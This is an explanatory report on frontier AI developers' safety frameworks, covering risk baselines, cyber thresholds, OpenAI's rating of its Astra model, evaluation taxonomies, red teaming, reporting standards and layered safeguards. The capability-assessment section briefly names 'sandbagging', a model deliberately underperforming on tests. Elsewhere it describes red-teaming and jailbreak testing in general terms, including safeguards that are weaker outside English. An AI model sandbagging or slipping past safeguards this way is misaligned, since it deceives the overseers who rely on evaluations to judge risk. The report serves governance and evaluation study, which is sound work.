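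| OpenAI | Rivals' released systems, when setting safeguards | Adjust its requirements, if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival |

OpenAI and Anthropic mix the approaches. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but its safeguard requirements can change with what rivals do. Anthropic also judged a model's abilities against a fixed year and took rivals into account when deciding on safeguards. Either company could find that a model had crossed a capability threshold, then release it with weaker safeguards than planned because a competitor's were even weaker.

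OpenAI's clause attracted criticism when the company published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI set conditions in its announcement. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI said it would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

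Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have less need for such a clause. A rival's dangerous release becomes part of their baseline, so their own models may need fewer safeguards. The positions the Forum listed don't require them to announce this, while OpenAI's clause commits it to telling the public.

Anthropic's clause could take effect earlier than OpenAI's, which applies once a rival has released a comparable system. Anthropic's also applied if a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent measures. An outsider would struggle to check that condition, because it depends on a forecast about another company's unreleased model.

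The argument for these clauses is that if attackers can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, restricting another one barely slows them and inconveniences legitimate users. Google made a version of this argument about some of its own mitigations, writing that their social value is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied".

This holds only to the extent that the rival's model is a good substitute. One model may be better at a particular step of an attack, cheaper to run or easier to get. An attacker with access to both can also switch to the other if one company fixes its safeguards.

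OpenAI's conditions only partly deal with this. Once a rival has raised the overall risk, a second model might not increase it "meaningfully", so that condition becomes easier to meet as the risk grows. The promise to stay more protective than the rival still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly better than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 9 out of 10 and the rival's scored 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still keep that promise.

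The Forum suggested that developers could commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. It didn't say whether the baseline means the most careful company, the average or the least careful one. A standard tied to the least careful company would fall whenever a more careless competitor appeared. OpenAI later asked for something firmer, calling in September 2026 for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Antitrust law determines whether competitors may agree on such a baseline among themselves.

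### Risk creep

The Forum calls the gradual growth of risk under a marginal baseline "risk creep". Suppose the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in a given year starts at 2%, and a developer must add safeguards if its release raises that chance by at least 3 percentage points. If five models are released and each adds 2 points, the chance rises to 12%, yet the rule doesn't require safeguards for any of them.

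| Release | Risk afterwards | Points added since the previous release | Points added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8% | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 12% | 2 | 10 |

A marginal test compares each release with the situation just before it. Each release adds 2 points, so the test never triggers, even though the risk rises from 2% to 12%. A fixed test compares each release with the original 2% and triggers at the second release, when the total increase reaches 4 points. The table shows what happens if nobody acts on the fixed test. If developers responded with safeguards that kept the total increase below 3 points, the risk would stay below 5%.

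Everyone in the example can follow the marginal rule and still produce this result. If five companies release one model each, each can truthfully claim it added only 2 points. The Frontier Model Forum's explanation of risk creep describes small increases that don't cross "net new" thresholds. The Forum also uses "net new" to describe Meta's position, so the warning applies most directly to Meta, although Amazon and Microsoft also compare their models with what is already available.

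But the fixed test can be unfair. The second developer adds no more risk than the first, yet only the second has to act. And if the first four companies have already released their models without safeguards, the total increase is 8 points. A fifth company whose model adds no risk would still fail the test, even though its safeguards would not reduce the total.

A better rule might use both comparisons. Each developer would measure what its own model adds, and someone would keep a running total for the industry. No company could keep that total alone, because it would need its rivals' test results. The Forum already runs an information-sharing agreement through which members could exchange those results, but it didn't propose a running total in the June report.

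Both tests also assume that someone can estimate the risk in percentage points, which the Forum says nobody can yet do reliably. In practice, developers compare abilities instead, and risk can creep up in the same way. In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Forum suggested that developers use computing power to pick out models for scrutiny, then compare each with a "reference model" to see whether it was a "material change" in general capability. If the reference is always the previous release, a long series of small improvements may never count as a material change, but if it stays the same for years, almost every new model will. The Forum didn't say how often to replace the reference model.

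### Thresholds for cyber attacks

In that report, the Frontier Model Forum applied its general account of frameworks to a specific danger for the first time. It found that members' cyber thresholds typically include variations on two ideas, a pattern it called an "emerging consensus". A model crosses the "non-expert uplift" threshold if it significantly enables people with limited cybersecurity expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. It crosses the "autonomous cyberattack" threshold if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

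The members' wordings, which the Forum listed as of January 2026, fit these two ideas only loosely. Only Amazon and Microsoft state how skilled the person receiving help is. Amazon specifies someone "moderately skilled", with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Google sets its threshold at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm at severe scale, but does not specify who receives the uplift. Meta and OpenAI describe what a model can do by itself. Meta also considers timing in one threshold, which concerns finding and exploiting critical flaws before defenders can find and fix them.

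"Significant" remains undefined, as in the biology brief. Another open question is whether to count the combined harm from many novice attackers or only the help a model gives to one attacker planning something large. Considering only the single attacker could miss a rise in risk spread across thousands of small attacks.

Cyber thresholds also depend on how well defended the target is. Several refer to systems that are "patched", "hardened" or protected by "state of the art" security, but the Forum acknowledged that there is limited agreement on what good security practice is. Security practice also changes over time. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a system that counts as hardened in 2026 may be much harder to break into than one that did in 2023. An unchanged model could fall back below a threshold because defences had improved.

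This makes a fixed baseline less attractive in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that can break into the well-protected systems of 2023 is not very dangerous if most organisations have since improved their defences, though it remains dangerous to those that haven't. The Forum also told developers to weigh the benefits their models bring to defenders, but it did not say how much benefit would justify a given level of risk.

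### OpenAI's classification of Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. By its definition, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
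2. It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

A "zero-day exploit" is an attack on a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI's lower level, High, covers a model that removes bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August the company had concluded only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls. The Forum's cyber report gives no guidance on whether a developer should act at that point or wait for a firm finding. It lists as an open question how much evidence is needed to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

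OpenAI published substantial evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

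Even with this evidence, an outsider would have trouble reproducing OpenAI's decision from the definition. OpenAI didn't state which of the two conditions Astra had met, though its description fits the first one better. It wrote that Astra can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, using the same phrase. This is looser than "without human intervention", since a person could step in occasionally without guiding every step. OpenAI may just have been using plainer language for the public, but the difference matters to anyone checking the result. OpenAI also didn't explain in the announcement how much the experts had helped Astra during the assessments they led.

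Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, also ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of challenges. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra found and exploited several zero-days that the older model had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. But most of the challenges that Irregular rated Medium or Hard remained unsolved, and neither model solved any rated Elite.

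Irregular's results support the Critical rating if "can" means that a model succeeds sometimes, but count against it if the model has to succeed regularly against difficult targets. It isn't clear, though, how closely Irregular's difficulty levels match OpenAI's idea of a hardened system. Meta's wording would resolve part of the ambiguity, because its threshold for zero-days requires "reliable exploitation".

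Someone relying only on the Frontier Model Forum's February report would probably have agreed that Astra needed more scrutiny. The report lists five abilities as strong signs that a model may have crossed one of the Forum's two cyber thresholds. OpenAI's evidence clearly shows one of them, discovering new zero-day exploits, and at least partly shows two others, gaining higher privileges within a system and attacking a hardened target autonomously. OpenAI's announcement has no results on planning attacks or developing complex malware. The Forum didn't say how many of the five are enough, but evidence of three would be a good reason to examine a model more closely.

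However, the outsider could not have arrived at "Critical", because the Forum's two thresholds have no levels. A model that automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets could cross the Forum's autonomous threshold, while OpenAI would rate it only High. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating, so an outsider using the Forum's text might have flagged that model too and seen no change of category when Astra arrived.

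The word "critical" could add to the confusion. The Forum wrote that models "are thought to cross a critical threshold" when their help meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. That threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. A model that saves a beginner a few days of work might cross the Forum's threshold without being able to find any unknown flaws.

The two texts also differ in their baselines. OpenAI's Critical definition describes what a model can do, regardless of what else is available. The Forum asks whether a model performs the five tasks "significantly better than other available baseline resources". If a rival had already released an equally capable model, that could have changed the result of the Forum's test but not OpenAI's rating.

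The rating alone did not settle whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that these must be in place for Astra even when only OpenAI's own staff use it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating, and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

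OpenAI justified the release in the words of its deployment threshold, declaring that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its evidence included tests in which people or programs try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyber attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't state in the announcement what refusal rate would have been too low for release. The standard may also change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

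## What counts as a safety evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, uses the term "safety evaluation" for any safety-relevant test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. This covers both an hour's quiz and an eight-week laboratory trial. It also covers two pieces of OpenAI's evidence on Astra, a benchmark of known software flaws and a browser attack that the model built in sessions led by experts. Because the term is so broad, readers learn very little from a company's announcement that it has evaluated a model unless the company also says what kind of test it ran and what the result allows it to conclude.

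### Red teaming and early good practice

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates real attackers, and used it loosely. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum published its first issue brief, *What is red teaming?* The Forum acknowledged that the term lacked clarity and defined it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

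The rest of the brief is four case studies from members, which have little in common. At Microsoft, more than 20 specialists explored GPT-4 in an open-ended way, and more than 50 later tested Bing Chat in weekly rounds with its safeguards on. OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals to probe GPT-4. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another, and collected about 500,000 that drew offensive replies. Anthropic, which called the process "more art than science", spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tested whether a model would help with dangers defined in advance.

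After any of these exercises, a developer could claim that testers had looked for faults and found particular ones, but not that no others remained. In Microsoft's second round, testers found new risks even though they started from a list the first round had produced. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an outside paper from January 2024, called a US executive order's description of red teaming "strikingly vague" and quoted the Forum's own admission in support.

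The Frontier Model Forum then published general advice on testing in July 2024, in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The paper recommends that developers consult experts on the relevant danger, vary the wording of their prompts, and test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. It also recommends that they consider measuring marginal risk, and that they publish some test questions but hide the rest, so that outsiders can judge the test but future models can't memorise it.

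The remaining piece of advice, to evaluate "systems as well as models", matters most for interpreting a company's claims. A chatbot is usually a model with filters and other safeguards around it. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, that result applies to the product as a whole. The underlying model may still be able to explain it, and someone who steals the model gets it without the filters.

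### The taxonomies of December 2024

On 20 December 2024 the Forum published two taxonomies, one for safety evaluations in general and one for biology. The general taxonomy separates a test's method from its objective. The methods are benchmarks, red teaming and controlled trials. The objectives are to find the limit of a model's abilities, to check its safeguards, or to measure uplift, usually through a controlled trial. A table also lists the claims that each kind of test would let a developer make.

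| Kind of test | What testers do | What the developer could claim | What it could not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score the model on standard questions or tasks | The model did better or worse than another on these tasks | A given score means a given level of danger |
| Red-teaming exercise | Probe for faults, often by acting as an attacker | Testers found these faults with this access and effort | No other faults exist |
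| Controlled trial, or uplift study | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | The model changed these people's results by this much | Other people with more time would gain the same |
| Maximal capability evaluation | Test the model before safeguards, using techniques that bring out its abilities | A particular kind of attacker could get about this much from the model | The released product is safe |
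| Safeguard evaluation | Test the model or product with safeguards in place | The safeguards held this often against these attacks | The model lacks the dangerous ability |

A single exercise can belong in more than one row. Running a benchmark on a model without safeguards helps show what the model can do, while running it on the finished product shows how well the safeguards work. A developer that reports only the finished product's score has not shown whether the model lacks harmful capabilities or the safeguards are blocking them.

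The Frontier Model Forum described a "maximal" evaluation as a search for the "maximum attainable limit" of a harmful ability, but also told testers to assume a specific attacker rather than one with unlimited resources. Its example is a thief who has copied the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much. A model therefore has a different maximum for each attacker, and a developer that reports a maximum needs to name the attacker it assumed.

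For biology, the Frontier Model Forum kept the three methods and added four subjects for testing:

- scientific knowledge, such as facts and concepts in biology
- scientific reasoning, such as interpreting a graph or reviewing research
- hazardous biological knowledge, meaning the detail someone needs at a particular stage of making and using a weapon
- automated processes, meaning work that the model does itself

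Tests of these subjects support different claims. A high score on general biology shows that a model would be useful to students, but not that it would help an attacker. A low score on one hazardous stage, such as acquiring materials, gives no information about the model's ability at another, such as releasing a pathogen. The 2025 threshold for help to non-experts doesn't clearly cover the case in which the model does most of the work, and tests of automated work come closest to that case.

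The two taxonomies also define red teaming differently. The Forum used the US government's phrase in the general one, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". It called red teaming "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive" in the biology one, and treated the exchange between human experts and the model as a key element. The automated exercise in Google DeepMind's case study fits the general definition much better than the biological one. So a developer could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model for biological risks even if no biologist had questioned the model.

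In an appendix, the Forum classified 18 published sources on biological evaluations by method. Twelve involved benchmarks, six involved red teaming and six involved controlled studies; some used two methods. Some of the sources are model cards that mention a test without describing it in depth. In this early period, claims to have evaluated a model for biological risk were most often based on a benchmark.

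### Three kinds of capability assessment

A developer can't determine from a test score alone whether its model has reached a capability threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, addresses how to make that determination. It uses "evaluation" for a structured test and "assessment" for what is usually several evaluations plus an analysis of what their results mean. The Forum described three common types.

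A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes days. The developer can argue that the new model is less capable than one it considered safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one it considered safe with specific safeguards and will have similar ones. If the benchmarks track the danger well, the developer could claim that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, but not that its decision about the old one was right. A lower score may reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") rather than a lack of ability. A model that has gained a new skill, such as operating a computer, may need separate testing even if its benchmark scores have dropped.

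In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify an obstacle that stops most would-be attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model removes it. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Testers often use a version of the model trained to refuse less, because an attacker might get past the normal refusals. If novices using the model still perform well below experts, the developer has evidence that the obstacle remains.

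That evidence depends on whether the experts chose the right obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum gave the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats but helps an attacker in some other way. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at practical details. New tools can change the result too, so the Forum suggested that developers might treat their findings as valid for a limited time.

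A threat simulation assessment imitates a large part of an attack with safe materials or in an isolated computer system. The trial of 153 novices is an example. A developer could use such a study to claim that a model made a measured difference, or no detectable difference, under those conditions. Finding no detectable difference wouldn't prove that there is no risk, because a small study can miss a real effect. Success in an equipped laboratory also wouldn't prove that an attacker could succeed without one.

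Simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggested running them periodically to judge the risk from AI models as a whole, rather than for every release. A developer would then have to argue that findings about other models apply to its own.

The three types form a rough sequence. A developer can begin with the relative assessment, move on to bottlenecks if the comparison is inconclusive, and simulate an attack if the model overcomes every obstacle that experts can identify. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a model that passes the first and quickest test may never undergo the others. The Forum advised developers to err on the side of testing too many models. It also acknowledged giving no detailed guidance on when an ability becomes concerning enough to require safeguards.

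### Is 58% "consistently lower" than 61%?

The Forum's example of a relative assessment is checking whether a new model scores "consistently lower" on biology benchmarks than a model already cleared for release. If the new model scores 58% and the old one 61%, each with a 95% margin of error of 4 points, the new model's underlying score is probably between 54% and 62%, and the old one's between 57% and 65%.

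The measured gap is 3 points, but its margin of error is larger than that of either score. If the errors are independent, the gap's margin is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the new model could be anywhere from 8.7 points worse to 2.7 points better. Without other evidence, the chance that it is really weaker is about 85%.

Whether the new model passes depends on the rule:

| Possible rule | Result | Reason |
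|---|---|---|
| The new score is lower | Pass | 58 is less than 61 |
| The gap is larger than its margin of error | Fail | 3 is less than 5.7 |
| The two ranges don't overlap | Fail | They overlap from 57% to 62% |
| The range for the gap rules out an improvement of more than 3 points | Pass | It stops at 2.7 |
| The range for the gap rules out an improvement of more than 2 points | Fail | It extends to 2.7 |

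These are all reasonable ways to decide whether one score is lower than another, but a company that chose its rule after seeing the results could nearly always find one that its model passed.

"Consistently" is also ambiguous, because it could mean scoring lower on every benchmark, on most of them, or each time testers repeat the same one. Suppose the new model is 3 points weaker on all of five independent benchmarks, with the same margins as before. It has an 85% chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark, but about a 45% chance of scoring lower on all five (0.85⁵). A rule requiring lower scores on all five would therefore reject this weaker model more than half the time. Allowing one exception would raise its chance of passing to about 84%, but the exception might be the benchmark closest to weapons work.

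A margin of error of 4 points corresponds to a test with nearly 600 questions, if each is marked right or wrong. Each test would need roughly 2,000 questions for a 3-point gap between the two models to exceed its margin of error. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can reduce that number, but somebody still has to decide how large an increase in score is tolerable.

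The Frontier Model Forum came close to proposing such a rule. It noted that many developers may decide in advance how large an increase in performance triggers a fuller assessment, and that small gains matter more as a model approaches a threshold, but it didn't suggest a figure. It also used other wording for the comparison, such as "broadly less performant", which would be easier to satisfy than "consistently lower" if the model scored higher on one benchmark.

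The choice of test can matter as much as the rule. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case involving OpenAI's models o1 and o3. Both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test when they had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required them to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. A relative assessment would have found no change with the easier format and a gain of 9 points with the harder one. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

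### What outsiders can see

An outsider could check a decision like the one about 58% and 61% only if the developer published enough detail. In biology, publishing it is risky because a description of what a model does well might guide someone who wants to misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes solving this problem by dividing the information into three tiers.

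| Tier | Who sees the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, an example task, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Selected government agencies, researchers, other developers and suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, and techniques for enhancing the model |
| Private | The developer and, where necessary, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets |

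Suppose a developer claims that its model can't significantly help a novice, and a university researcher outside the trusted networks wants to check. She can see the score, the general type of test and perhaps a sample question. She would also need to know which attack the test represents (the threat model), how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and why the developer considers the score reassuring. Most of that information is reserved for the trusted networks. She can check whether the developer's conclusion contradicts its published results, but usually not whether the results justify it.

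Many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing. The Frontier Model Forum noted this in a footnote but said there wasn't enough agreement to put the information in the public tier. It suggested that developers might instead publish general principles or the number of hours spent. The secrecy therefore reflects a split among experts rather than a settled view that publication is dangerous.

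The tier can also depend on the result. The Forum marked four kinds of public information this way, including which models the developer tested and its main findings. If a test reveals a serious weakness, the developer should not publicize it before fixing it. A missing result is therefore hard for outsiders to interpret, since it could mean bad news, ordinary caution or an incomplete report.

Some of the experts argued that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks an ability. Their argument is persuasive because attackers gain less from details about a model that can't help them, and other people may rely on the developer's claim. The Forum reported the argument but didn't make it a recommendation.

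### STREAM and three model reports

In August 2025 a group that included researchers from GovAI, METR and SecureBio proposed a more demanding approach, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The group consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies, and cited the Forum's work on types of evaluation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting it in full.

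To earn half a point on one criterion, a company must say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must give the score ranges, justify them and say whether it chose them before the test. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, so a model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert-level skill, and one that scores higher needs more testing.

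The main differences from the Forum's texts are these:

| What a reader wants to know | The Forum's texts | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Which scores would matter? | An assessment report may explain how the developer chose its thresholds | State the ranges, the reasons and when the developer set them |
| How certain is the score? | Results may include a margin of error | Give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
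| How did testers bring out the model's abilities? | Share the details with trusted experts | Publish enough detail, or have an independent body confirm sensitive parts |
| What would have changed the conclusion? | No requirement | State it, and say whether the company registered it in advance |
| Did the people interpreting the results disagree? | No requirement | Describe any notable disagreement |

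The provision for sensitive details is the most helpful one for the university researcher. A company can withhold them without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them for the report. She still can't see the details, but she can read a statement about them from someone other than the company.

Under STREAM, the company would have to publish its margins of error and explain what the scores meant, so a reader could see which rule it had used and whether it had picked the rule afterwards. The standard would not determine whether 58% is consistently lower than 61%. McCaslin and colleagues stated that it measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could earn a high score by fully describing a badly designed test.

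In October 2025, Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives for different kinds of test, so the study counted 23. For eight of these, at least one report fully met the criterion for some test. For another eight, at least one report met the criterion partly, but none met it fully. No report met the other seven.

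For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but left out the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test. Google's comparison with its own earlier models had shown only that the new one was somewhat better.

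Anthropic's report included a private benchmark on biological weapons with 33 questions, but gave no example question. A score of about 60% on a test that short would have a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or complex planning.

In March 2025 the Forum recommended that public reports include one question from each benchmark, with any dangerous details removed. All three companies are members, and their reports came out between April and June, yet Reed and colleagues found no example question in any of the reports. They also found no full account of how testers had brought out a model's abilities, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed a conclusion.

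The study is limited because it covers only three reports, all written before STREAM existed, and because applying the criteria took judgement. Two people usually assessed each test separately, then discussed their differences with the third author. They settled a few disagreements by majority vote. The companies' safety teams could comment before the authors finalised the results.

Reed and colleagues urged companies to list in advance the evidence that would raise their estimate of the risk, even if they later revised the list. The Frontier Model Forum was more hesitant about registering plans in advance. It agreed that doing so can stop developers from adjusting their criteria after seeing the results, but thought the practice "may sometimes be undesirable" because testers often discover flaws in a new method only once they start using it. An indicative list that companies may revise publicly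 would address most of that concern.

A good reporting format does not ensure that companies use it, either. *Evaluation Cards*, a June 2026 paper on another format, observes that most such formats "remain proposals on paper".

### Testing in more than one language

A developer's claims may also hold only for the language it tested in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) notes that tests for these risks are mostly in English. This publication followed voluntary commitments announced in New Delhi in February, which included a clear but non-binding requirement for multilingual evaluations, according to *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026).

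A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language or in a prompt that mixes two languages. English tests can also understate what a model knows if the relevant material is mainly in other languages. In joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, officials from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. The automated graders also disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, so automated scores in those languages might be wrong even if the test itself was good.

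The Forum wrote that the goal in these areas is "measuring user uplift, rather than just model policy compliance". A count of refusals can't measure uplift, so the Forum called for a separate baseline for each language, using searches in that language. The same answer could add little for an English speaker but a lot for someone whose language has few technical sources online.

No developer can test every language thoroughly, so the Forum suggested full testing for some, basic testing for others and a minimum level for those with few resources. Developers would choose the languages according to the number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers and similar factors. The Forum also advised against relying on a single overall score. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in nine languages and 50% in a tenth, the average is about 93%, but an attacker can use the tenth language. The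 Forum left common rules on disclosure for future work, including datasheets that would list each test's threat model and baseline.

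## What counts as an adequate safeguard and an outside check

Once a developer knows how often its safeguards work, it has to decide whether that is often enough, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe it. The Frontier Model Forum published three papers on these decisions in 2025. *Frontier Mitigations*, a technical report of 30 June, surveys the safeguards that members use or are researching. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, an issue brief of 30 July, covers safeguards against biological misuse. *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report of 4 August, covers checks by outsiders.

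### Five classes of safeguard

In *Frontier Mitigations*, the Frontier Model Forum sorted safeguards into five classes according to how they lower the risk.

| Class | How it works | Example | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeps dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model | Removing hazardous documents from the training data | Medicine and cyber defence need much of the same knowledge |
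| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model not to use dangerous abilities that it has | Training on examples of good refusals | The abilities remain, and the model may refuse legitimate questions |
| Detection and intervention | Watches how people use the model and responds | A program that spots and blocks dangerous answers | Catching more misuse tends to mean blocking more harmless requests |
| Access control | Limits who can use the model and what it can do | Releasing the model to a small group first | Identity checks burden honest users and raise privacy concerns |
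| Supporting ecosystem | Helps other people defend themselves | Helping companies that screen orders for DNA | The developer doesn't control these defences |

A company that says its safeguards are in place could mean any of these, and not every company can use all of them. For instance, a developer that lets anyone download its model can't watch how people use it, so the developer has to rely more on what it does during training.

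The 2025 report covers only measures applied to a model or the system around it. It leaves out organisational security, governance and safety culture, although the Forum's 2024 brief on the components of frameworks counted protecting a model from theft as part of mitigation. The Forum was probably just limiting the report's scope. Still, someone who used the 2025 report as a checklist could pass a company whose model is easy to steal.

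The biology brief covers the same five classes in more detail. The Frontier Model Forum listed 17 technical safeguards, counting three kinds of refusal training separately. Seven appear in some members' frameworks but not all, and eight are experimental or only proposed. Removing specific knowledge after training is in both groups. The Forum named only two safeguards as commonly used, refusal training and automated monitoring of what users ask and what the model answers. It added measures outside developers' control, such as export controls and the vetting of laboratory staff, partly because one company's safeguards may become obsolete if another trains an equally capable model without any.

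The Forum also observed in the brief that the frameworks list general safeguards but "do not specify how or which of these techniques are well suited" to biological risks. The Forum made no claims about an ideal combination either, explaining that researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards withstand attack. As a result, a company with two of the 17 safeguards and a company with ten could both cite the brief in support of their choices.

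### Showing that safeguards work

The Forum gave more detail on how to test safeguards. According to *Frontier Mitigations*, developers may begin by testing each safeguard separately. For a filter, they might measure what share of dangerous requests it catches and how many harmless requests it blocks. They can then test the safeguards together, using their own staff, outside red teams, academics with special access, or rewards for anyone who reports a weakness. The Forum warned that a company's own staff, though they know the system best, may have blind spots. Testing can continue after release, because a safeguard may stop working over time.

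The Frontier Model Forum wrote that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. If a safeguard holds under those conditions, the result is more likely to be conservative. This practice would help an outsider more than the others in the report, because an outsider could ask any company whether it did this and get a yes or no.

Testing safeguards together matters because they may all miss the same requests. The Forum's argument for using several layers is that when one fails, the others can still hold, which the brief describes as having layers with "uncorrelated failure modes". Suppose a company has three safeguards and each stops 90% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, a hundred times as many. Two companies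 could publish identical scores for each layer and differ by that much in the protection they provide.

Only a test of the whole system can tell these cases apart, and the Forum's two texts differ on such tests. *Frontier Mitigations* says that developers evaluate safeguards "both individually and as integrated systems". The biology brief, from a month later, says that developers can test them "individually or in combination", so a company that tested each layer separately and multiplied the results would satisfy the brief.

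The report's last two steps are less established. Some developers had begun to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards working, by combining test results with experts' views about who might attack and how hard they would try. Some had also begun to write out their full safety argument, including the claims, the evidence and the assumptions connecting the two. The Forum's example is Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 safeguards, which explained why the company considered the remaining risk low enough and listed what had to stay true for the safeguards to keep working. For behavioural safeguards, though, the Forum conceded that the field lacks reliable ways to assess how well the training has worked.

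### "Sufficiently", "appropriately" and "effectively"

After all this testing, a company must still meet its own framework's condition for release. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft's must "effectively reduce potential harms".

These terms can be applied to Astra's test results. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

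Microsoft's wording is the easiest to satisfy. If the test requests resemble real ones, a drop of four-fifths is surely an effective reduction, however much harm the remaining requests could do. Amazon's "appropriately" requires comparing the safeguard with the danger, so the same 8.5% might be fine for a model that helps with petty fraud and unacceptable for one that can break into a power grid. In OpenAI's phrase, "minimize" suggests getting the risk as low as possible, and a critic could ask what else OpenAI might have done. But "sufficiently" suggests that the company may stop earlier, at a point someone has to specify.

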